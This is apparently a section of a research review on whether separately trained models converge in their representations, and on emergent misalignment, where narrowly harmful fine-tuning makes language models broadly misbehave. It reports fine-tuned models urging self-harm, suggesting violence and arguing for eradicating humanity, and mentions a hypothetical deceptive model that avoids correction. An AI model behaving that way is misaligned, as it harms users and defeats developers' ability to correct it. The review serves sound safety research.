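### The hypothesis and its proposed causes

The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, a photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are both shadows of the same object. If a vision model and a language model each recover the structure behind their data, both should represent an apple as more similar to an orange than to a lorry.

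Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer are left that work for models that can do many tasks. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one, while small models miss it in different ways. Finally, networks have an inductive bias towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues conjecture that this bias gets stronger with size.

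They also prove convergence in an idealised world. A contrastive learner is a model that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together or came from unrelated moments. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

If red and orange appear together twice as often as chance would predict, their pointwise mutual information is the natural log of 2, or about 0.69. The same events produce both the pictures and the words, so a learner that sees pictures and one that reads words arrive at the same similarities between colors.

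The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with no information lost in either. Real data don't meet that condition. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, and no picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that researchers may be producing some of the convergence by building similar systems.

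### Comparing neighbours and comparing distances

Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares the k items that each model represents as most similar to a given test item. If the two models' lists are {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}, they share two items out of three, so the overlap is 2/3. The score is the average overlap across all items in the test set. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions.

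Two unrelated models would still share some neighbours by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that for k neighbours per item and n items, the expected fraction shared is k/(n − 1). With three neighbours and 1,000 items, that is 3/999, or about 0.003.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring the average fraction of each example's ten nearest neighbours that two models shared. Chance would give about 0.01. Better language models tended to overlap more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some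 noise or poor agreement.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also takes account of how similar the items are. For each model, researchers make a table with a row and a column for every item and enter the similarity of each pair. They then centre the table so that every row and column averages zero. If A and B are the two centred tables, then

CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers every cell. CKA is 1 if one table is a positive multiple of the other, and rotating a representation or rescaling it uniformly makes no difference.

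The two measures can disagree. Suppose each model represents an input as a single number. CKA is then the square of the correlation between the two models' numbers. One model puts a cat at 0, a dog at 4 and a car at 9, and another puts them at 0, 1 and 20. In both models the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the car's nearest neighbour is the dog. With k = 1 the overlap is perfect, but CKA is only 0.84 because the second model puts the car much further from the animals, relative to the distance between the cat and the dog.

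### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger and colleagues argue that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider models use more numbers to represent each input, which raises CKA even between unrelated representations if the test set is small. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

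To correct for both effects, they shuffle the test set so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and recompute the best match over all layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores to expect from unrelated pairs. They take a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and calculate

calibrated score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t)

with negative results set to zero. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

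Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement of items or even on the distances between neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

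*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) replied that the calibration can itself remove the trend. The CKA expected by chance varies between layers and is highest in those whose representations vary in many directions. When researchers calibrate a best match over all layers, the layer with the highest chance score tends to set the threshold, even if the best match is in another layer.

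Suppose a small model has an observed score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.45 and 0.35. The observed score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.25 to 0.15. Shi and colleagues found a similar reversal in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the models or at the end, calibration did not change the trend's sign. The evidence against global convergence is therefore weaker than it first appeared, though this result doesn't establish that convergence occurs.

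Neighbour overlap depends on how many items are in the test set. In a small set, an item may have the same neighbours in two models only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared one vision model with one language model on progressively larger sets. The overlap among each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. With millions of items available, the nearest match to a picture of a car might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

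The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours to 1% of the set, so the models' representations still matched at the level of broad categories. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale of the comparison. But pairs of text models and pairs of image models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so the finer scale alone can't explain why the overlap between image and text models was so much lower.

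Comparisons within one kind of data are more relevant to runs of a single language-model recipe. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed captions of photographs. Within a category, such as one breed of dog, the distances between items fell in nearly the same order across models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models can therefore agree closely on fine detail, at least for descriptions of pictures.

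Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, which earlier comparisons had mixed together, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure connects all the items with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts how many links two models share. This overlap also tended to rise with model size after calibration. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours. The paper concludes that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

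Their strictest tests require almost exact agreement. At the middle of three settings, a 1% difference in length reduces the credit for a shared link to about 0.37, and at the strictest setting it reduces the credit to almost nothing, so some loss of agreement was to be expected. Shi and colleagues also object to the global measure, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The tree therefore adds little evidence of global agreement beyond what nearest neighbours provide.

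In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer a reason why models might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They treat a representation as a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "red". Two inputs are neighbours if they share many attributes, and models can agree on that even if they weight the attributes differently. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, much as Fehlauer and colleagues found for predictions.

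### Whether training makes models more alike

The Platonic hypothesis suggests that learning makes models' representations more similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) found the opposite when it compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between versions of the models with random weights and 0.612 between the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 against 0.435.

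These networks have similar architectures, so they process text in similar ways before they have learned anything. Untrained models' predictions were alike for a similar reason. High similarity alone is therefore poor evidence of shared knowledge. The CKA figures are also uncalibrated. Gröger and colleagues expect CKA to be too high when there are few inputs compared with the number of values a model uses to represent each one. Here there are only 800 questions, and many of these models use thousands of values for each. The neighbour overlaps are less prone to that bias and show the same pattern.

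How similar trained models are also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang identified the first layer at which a simple classifier could predict from a model's activations whether its answer would be right. Average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to process a question similarly and then diverge as they prepare an answer.

These models came from different developers, so the results don't show how far two runs of one recipe diverge when they start from different seeds. Shi and colleagues studied this in a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. As in the two-matrix network of Braun and colleagues, an invertible matrix can change the representation without changing the output. They prove that under an idealised form of gradient descent, two runs from independent random starting weights will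 almost certainly end with a CKA below 1. The difference comes from the starting weights, so more data doesn't remove it.

With weight decay, by contrast, all the best solutions for a given dataset have the same distances between inputs, so two runs that each reach one of them agree fully. Das and colleagues also used weight decay in the training recipe that erased the effect of starting weights in their image classifiers. However, when Shi and colleagues tested trained networks that didn't meet their proofs' assumptions, the results contradicted several of their predictions.

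### One method with different frequencies

Two models with similar representations may still use them differently. Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. As a post hoc explanation, they suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to resemble one another.

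Researchers have tested the idea more directly on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned this task through grokking, the sudden learning that Hubinger cited as evidence of low path dependence.

The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113. The whole number k is a frequency, which determines how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. To add a and b, the network combines their cosines and sines using the identity

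cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of

cos[2πk(a + b − c)/113]

which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. In the example above, with k = 1, the correct answer 37 scores 1 and the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998. With k = 40, the score for 38 drops to −0.61. If the network adds the scores from both frequencies, 37 gets 2 and 38 gets only 0.39. But 40 still gets 1.91, so using more frequencies makes the result more reliable.

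Nanda and colleagues found five main frequencies in the network they studied most closely. There are 56 distinct frequencies, so 3,819,816 sets of five are possible. If every set were equally likely, two runs would have about a 61% chance of sharing no frequency. Nothing in the task favours any single frequency, because multiplying every number by the same factor (and keeping the remainder) swaps the frequencies without changing the addition problem. Two networks can therefore use the same method and answer all 12,769 possible sums identically without sharing a frequency.

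Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended this work in *A Toy Model of Universality*, also from 2023, by training small networks on a wider class of problems, including combining two reorderings of a list into one. They described their evidence as mixed. A single mathematical account covered the family of solutions the networks learned, but which of these solutions a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

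*The Clock and the Pizza*, published the same year by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, found that networks do not all add in the same way. Some use the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which adds the two angles. Others use a "pizza" method, which averages the two positions on the circle. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the direction of that line depends on the sum of the two numbers. If the two positions are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. Small changes to the settings or starting weights could determine which method a network learned, and some networks used several methods at once.

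In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that such differences are smaller than they look. They proposed that, at a more abstract level, networks for modular addition all follow the same procedure, which they compare to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows how a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, the networks combine several rough clues that each fit many possible answers but together fit only one. On this view, clock and pizza networks produce the clues differently but use them in the same way.

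Researchers also find it hard to be sure they have identified a network's algorithm correctly. Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks that combine reorderings of five or six items and described a different algorithm from the one Chughtai and colleagues had reported for the same kind of problem. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues tested their own explanation, which draws on both earlier ones, more strictly by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For reorderings of five items, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. For the others, the explanation may have been incomplete or the proof method too weak.

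Whether two runs share an algorithm therefore depends partly on how abstractly one describes it. In modular addition, a difference in algorithm has no practical effect because researchers can check every possible input. It could matter in a language model, where nobody can check every input.

### From shared concepts to shared values

Some researchers hope that convergence will help with alignment, because models that share human concepts may be easier to direct towards human goals. The alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an early version of this idea in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He explains that an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away, as the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its many molecules. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are abstractions of this kind, and that many kinds of mind will arrive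 at roughly the same ones. If goodness were such a concept, any capable model would learn it, and developers would only have to make it the model's goal.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes the weaker claim that learners may develop similar concepts when they have similar data and similar pressures, above all the pressure to compress information. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes separately because both had to swim fast. The similarity also depended on both having a backbone, since squid hunt in the same water and look quite different. Convergence of this kind would not mean that the concepts are part of the structure of the world, or that they would survive a change in architecture or training.

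The post's main example is image recognition. An ordinary classifier and a person agree about which photographs show apples, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make the classifier label an apple a toaster. Their concepts of an apple therefore match on natural photographs but differ on images altered to fool the classifier. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several image resolutions, the changes needed to fool them began to make sense to people. For example, an elephant altered to be classified as a dinosaur had green skin and spikes. Classifiers can therefore learn a human-like concept, but whether they do depends on the design of the network.

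The author worries that a model's concept of goodness may be like the ordinary classifier's concept of an apple. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, an earlier Anthropic model, learned a general concept of good. If that concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, it should hold up as models become more powerful and people rely on them more. If models converge on it only under narrow conditions, it could match the human concept in nearly every ordinary case but diverge under strong optimisation, such as extensive reinforcement learning. Agreement between several runs wouldn't show which is true, since the runs share the same conditions, and the author doesn't claim to know. One commenter guessed that "good" is not a natural abstraction, but accepted that it might be useful for predicting people.

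That last possibility matters because language models learn mostly from human text. *An Ontology of Representations* objects that current systems converge on the statistical patterns of a world that humans have already measured and described, rather than on reality. This might help models learn human values, but they also learn about cruelty and deceit from the same text. Separate harmful fine-tunes can also converge on similar internal directions for misbehaviour. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but to reflect those biases more accurately rather than lose them.

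Finding the same internal state in two models doesn't establish what concept the state represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply to models a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a state usually responds to dogs but also to horses in poor light, it might represent "dog" or "dog or dimly lit horse". A matching state in a second model doesn't settle the question, because it may respond to dimly lit horses too. Similarly, a shared state that responds to good actions might represent goodness or what people tend to praise. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

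A model can have a correct concept of human values without acting on it. A commenter on the convergent-abstractions post observed that people have concepts of both egoism and altruism, but that their instincts determine which they practise. Hubinger's deceptive model is an extreme case, since it uses its accurate representation of the developers' wishes to avoid correction. So even if ten runs all represented human values in the same way, all of them or none of them might be aligned.

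Shared concepts could still make alignment more likely. If pretraining reliably produces the ethical concepts that Wheaton's argument relies on, every model will have them before fine-tuning begins. But the argument also requires that fine-tuning make the model act on those concepts.

Usama and Chang give a small example of information that models share but barely use. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's internal numbers whether its answer would be right, then applied it to other models, where it was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed this information from the models, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of questions. The classifier's advantage is slight, and the models may store the same information in a form they did not remove. But the method suits the question about values because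 it tests whether a concept affects a model's actions, not only whether the model represents it.

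## Separate harmful fine-tunes that reach similar misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. Others then produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other data. When fine-tunes start from the same model, different harmful datasets often lead to similar misalignment, and some of the fine-tuned models even rely on the same attention heads. But the resemblance depends on the format of the data, and the fine-tuning method can determine whether broad misalignment appears at all.

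### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Betley's team fine-tuned a model on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seemed to matter.

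Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable. Betley's team found that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a set of 48. In most of these experiments, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes nonsense.

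Many of the experiments use low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, because it is cheap. It freezes each of the model's original weight matrices W and learns a small correction to it:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts all of its weights, about 26 million. With a rank of 32, B is 5,120 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,120, so the correction has only 327,680 weights and can change W in at most 32 independent directions.

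### Three attention heads in common

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used low-rank fine-tuning to train three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on reckless advice about extreme sports.

To find the heads involved, they took 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. They ran both answers through a fine-tuned copy of the model and subtracted its average internal state on the aligned answers from its average on the misaligned ones, which gave a direction associated with misalignment. Then, for each of the 368 heads in the first 23 layers, they replaced that head's output in the original model with the same head's output from the fine-tuned copy, one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how far each replacement moved the original model's internal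 state along the direction.

Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, we would expect about 0.0009 heads to appear in all three. But chance is a weak comparison because the copies began with identical heads, and a head that already strongly influenced later layers could rank highly in any of them.

Haseeb and Tahir next tested whether the heads affect behaviour. While each copy was writing its answers, they replaced the outputs of its own five top-ranked heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

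| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five top heads reverted | With random heads reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Misaligned answers fell sharply for finance and sports. For the medical copy, the selected heads reduced them by 10.6 points more than the random heads did (95% interval 1.7 to 20.2), but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. The first two percentages in each row come from 144 answers to only nine questions, and the last is an average over ten random sets of heads on the same questions.

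Only three of the five heads in each set were common to all three copies, so these falls don't isolate the effect of the shared heads. Haseeb and Tahir tested the shared heads by moving their outputs from one copy to another and measuring how strongly the receiving copy preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. If reverting the heads lowers this preference by 10 units and using another copy's heads instead restores 6, the recovery is 0.6. Average recoveries ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were partly interchangeable. All the fixed answers came from the medical copy, which may have made the three copies look more alike than they are.

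The experiment had one run per dataset, all three with the same random seed, so it can't show whether a second run on the medical data would rely on the same heads.

### Shared weights and a shared start

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in weight updates, the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Updates from different harmful datasets had relatively high cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The updates' main directions of change also overlapped.

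Arturi and colleagues also mixed the weights of pairs of fine-tuned models, as in the earlier tests of linear connectivity. The mixed models stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. They conclude that training on different narrow tasks moves the weights along the same set of directions.

Connectivity is weaker evidence here than it is between separate pretraining runs. If W₀ stands for the original weights and Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two updates, a mixture has the weights

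W₀ + αΔ₁ + (1 − α)Δ₂

Every mixture contains the whole original model, so it should remain coherent as long as the updates are small. Each update causes misalignment by itself, so combining half of each might also cause it, even if the updates pointed in different directions.

In both experiments, the fine-tunes in each comparison start from the same pretrained model, and that shared start may explain their similarity. The results therefore can't show that models from separate pretraining runs would become misaligned in the same way. The jailbreak experiment gives a reason for caution, since models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely on what to refuse than models from different runs did.

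Nadaf offers evidence that the shared starting point is a large part of the explanation. Nadaf gave an ordinary 14-billion-weight Qwen model the same response twice, after an instruction describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in the model's internal states reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf found the four main directions of this difference for each of four unrelated subjects, including code and sports. On a scale where identical sets of directions score 1, the sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 expected for random sets.

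This structure existed before any harmful fine-tuning. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Harmful fine-tunes plausibly resemble one another because each strengthens a way of speaking that the model already learned. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so they are not specific to broad misalignment.

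In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trace part of this structure to pretraining. They extracted misalignment directions from fine-tuned versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and added them to other models that shared only its pretraining and had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning. The effect was small. About 2.8% of these models' answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% after adding a random direction.

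### Datasets that lead in other directions

Much of the evidence for a common direction comes from datasets of bad answers to requests for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to other kinds of data, including insecure code and conversations in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the conversations as programming exercises with the same content.

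| Starting model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

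The directions from fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on odd musical tastes were nearly as similar as any that earlier work had reported, though the two have little in common morally. Rewriting the medical advice as code reduced the similarity more than changing the subject did. The apparent convergence on misalignment may therefore be partly convergence on a style of conversation.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code fine-tune raised them to 15.28%, even though both fine-tunes began from the same model. This is hard to reconcile with a single direction that all harmful fine-tunes share. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo and colleagues did suppress misalignment in one fine-tune using directions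 from another, but those fine-tunes were trained on more similar data.

A high cosine similarity can also be misleading. A model's internal states vary far more along some directions than others, so two unrelated differences may look similar because both lie mostly along those directions. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the states to even out the variation. The similarity between the financial and sports directions then fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the closest pair, insecure code and medical advice, had a similarity of only 0.27. But when they repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning from the same starting model with different seeds, the directions had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Changing the data therefore usually changed the direction much more than changing the seed did.

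The directions that harmful fine-tunes share may not be specific to harm. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights on harmful answers and, separately, on mathematical word problems. They also measured how alignment training had changed the weights. The strongest overlap was between the harmful update and the mathematical one. If safety had its own set of directions, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, because the two change safety in opposite ways.

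Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data and removed the leading alignment directions from the resulting update. The models became less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Two harmful fine-tunes might therefore overlap in the weights simply because most fine-tuning uses those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, so their result doesn't establish this for emergently misaligned models. The heads Haseeb and Tahir identified were somewhat more specific. Reverting the medical copy's five heads in a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice barely changed that copy's preferences.

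The behaviour of the fine-tuned models varies as well. Domingues and colleagues applied low-rank fine-tuning to eight open models with 13 datasets each, and tested the resulting 104 models for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They measured each change relative to the room left for it:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceived users in 20% of cases before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

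Scores on the standard eight questions were a good guide to how much a model had changed overall, but a poor guide to how it had changed. Among pairs of models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions, despite a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Many pairs also differ in their starting model, so the fine-tuning data can't explain all of this variation. The most misaligned models had more similar misbehaviour profiles, possibly because they had less room to differ.

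In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three subjects with four tasks: giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising. Misalignment from training on harmful medical tutoring spread more readily to tutoring in finance or sports than to other medical tasks. Two models fine-tuned on the same subject but different tasks may therefore misbehave in different situations.

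### Twenty-nine learning schedules

If a model can fit harmful data without becoming broadly misaligned, a different path through training might find that solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such a path in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by varying the learning rate schedule. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others occasionally raised it again, which could in principle move a run from one loss basin to another. All the runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and used low-rank fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

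The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which the one that fitted the training data better (had a lower training loss) also behaved better on unrelated questions. For each set of questions, they recorded the largest such exception, measured as the gap in alignment score between the two runs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Number of questions | Largest exception, everyday questions | Largest exception, questions about harm |
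|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 (everyday) or 320 (harm) | 4.1 | 1.5 |

None of the 29 schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* fitted the financial data equally well while producing meaningfully better broad behaviour. A few seemed to offer a real improvement when tested on only 24 questions, but their lead shrank as Zhang and colleagues added more, as it would if most of it were noise. On the full set of questions about harm, the runs averaged about 18 points out of 100, and those that fitted the financial data more closely tended to score worse.

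This is evidence of low path dependence, but only with respect to the schedule. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may have reached the same solution or different ones that all produce misalignment. They ran this test on one dataset and one model. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which general misalignment was easier to learn than narrow misalignment, which raises the question of whether training tends to produce it because it is simpler.

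When a run stops may matter more than how its learning rate varies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) followed the fine-tuning of 12 open models, with 8 to 671 billion weights, over several seeds. Broad misalignment appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. With medical data, stopping early kept the models from becoming generally untruthful in 67% of cases. The two results are compatible because stopping early gives up a little of the fit to the training data, while Zhang and colleagues were looking for an improvement with no trade-off.

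### Low-rank against full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt found a much larger difference by changing the fine-tuning method. They trained their 32-billion-weight Qwen model on Betley's insecure code with both low-rank and full fine-tuning, using the same examples and number of steps. Over four seeds, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after low-rank fine-tuning and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. For matched models trained on secure code, the rate was 0.2% or below.

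The two methods had used different learning rates and some different software, so Drake and Eberstadt repeated the comparison with these held the same. The gap remained, at 3.5% against 0.1%. The fully fine-tuned model often answered ordinary questions with code, which may also have contributed to the gap by leaving less opportunity to say anything objectionable. But even among its coherent prose answers, no more than 1.6% were misaligned across several training recipes.

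In one of their runs, full fine-tuning fitted the data about as well as low-rank fine-tuning had, and only six of 800 answers were misaligned. This is close to the result that Zhang and colleagues' schedules had failed to produce, although most of the answers were code. The apparent lack of a way to fit harmful data without misalignment may therefore be due to low-rank fine-tuning rather than to the data.

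Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small correction to the weights lacks the capacity for a separate solution to the narrow task, so training makes use of the misaligned persona that the model already has. With more capacity, the model can learn to write insecure code and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. As they raised the rank of the correction, misaligned answers became rarer:

| Rank of the correction | Misaligned answers |
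|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
| 64 | 1.3% |

These figures come from a single seed at one learning rate. Higher-rank corrections also fitted the training data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. The same ranks produced little misalignment in Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion weights.

Models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers at similar rates after low-rank fine-tuning (25.1%) and full fine-tuning (22.1%). Drake and Eberstadt then tried to prevent this by steering the model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning. Misaligned answers instead rose from about 19% to 28%, whereas Nadaf had eliminated them by removing directions. The two experiments differed in model size, fine-tuning method and how the researchers found the directions. Still, the rise suggests that a model can become broadly misaligned without relying on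 the direction researchers identified, so similar behaviour does not prove that models share a mechanism.

Results also varied by seed. With one of five seeds, low-rank fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, no more often than its secure-code control. A laboratory that had run only this seed would have concluded that the data were harmless. All five full fine-tunes stayed at or below 0.75%, so on this measure full fine-tuning produced less misalignment and more consistent results across seeds.

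### Changing the starting model

The same harmful data can have very different effects on different models. Averaged over datasets and kinds of misbehaviour, the shifts that Domingues and colleagues measured ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model with 14 billion weights to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little because it has an unusual architecture, parts of which the low-rank correction left unchanged. The Ministral model also lost some general ability, so part of its shift may reflect poorer answers rather than misalignment. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility, while Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment.

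Even the result of Betley's comparison between insecure and educational code depends on the model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison with the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, the order was, if anything, reversed. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational framing.

None of these experiments compares harmful fine-tunes of models that differ only in their pretraining seed. Such a comparison would separate the effect of the harmful data from that of the shared starting model. If fine-tunes of separately pretrained models misbehaved in similar ways, the data and pretraining recipe would be the likely cause. If only fine-tunes of the same pretrained model did, the outcome would depend on what that model happened to learn in pretraining.

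Fine-tuning can also realign separate misaligned models. Askin and colleagues trained models that one of their 12 datasets had made misaligned on aligned answers from another. Nearly every aligned dataset reduced broad misalignment to almost zero, whatever the subject or task of the harmful one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that shifts towards or away from misalignment can be highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. But if fine-tuning can so easily make the same pretrained model aligned or misaligned, similarity among its harmful fine-tunes is a poor predictor of whether other training would leave it aligned.

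## Shared errors and preferences among models from different developers

Each developer has its own training recipe, so if models from different developers agree, convergence extends beyond repeated runs of one recipe. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that models from different developers share many wrong answers and default choices. How surprising this is depends on how much agreement is expected between unrelated models. The evidence for shared values is weaker than the evidence for shared errors.

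### Wrong answers in common

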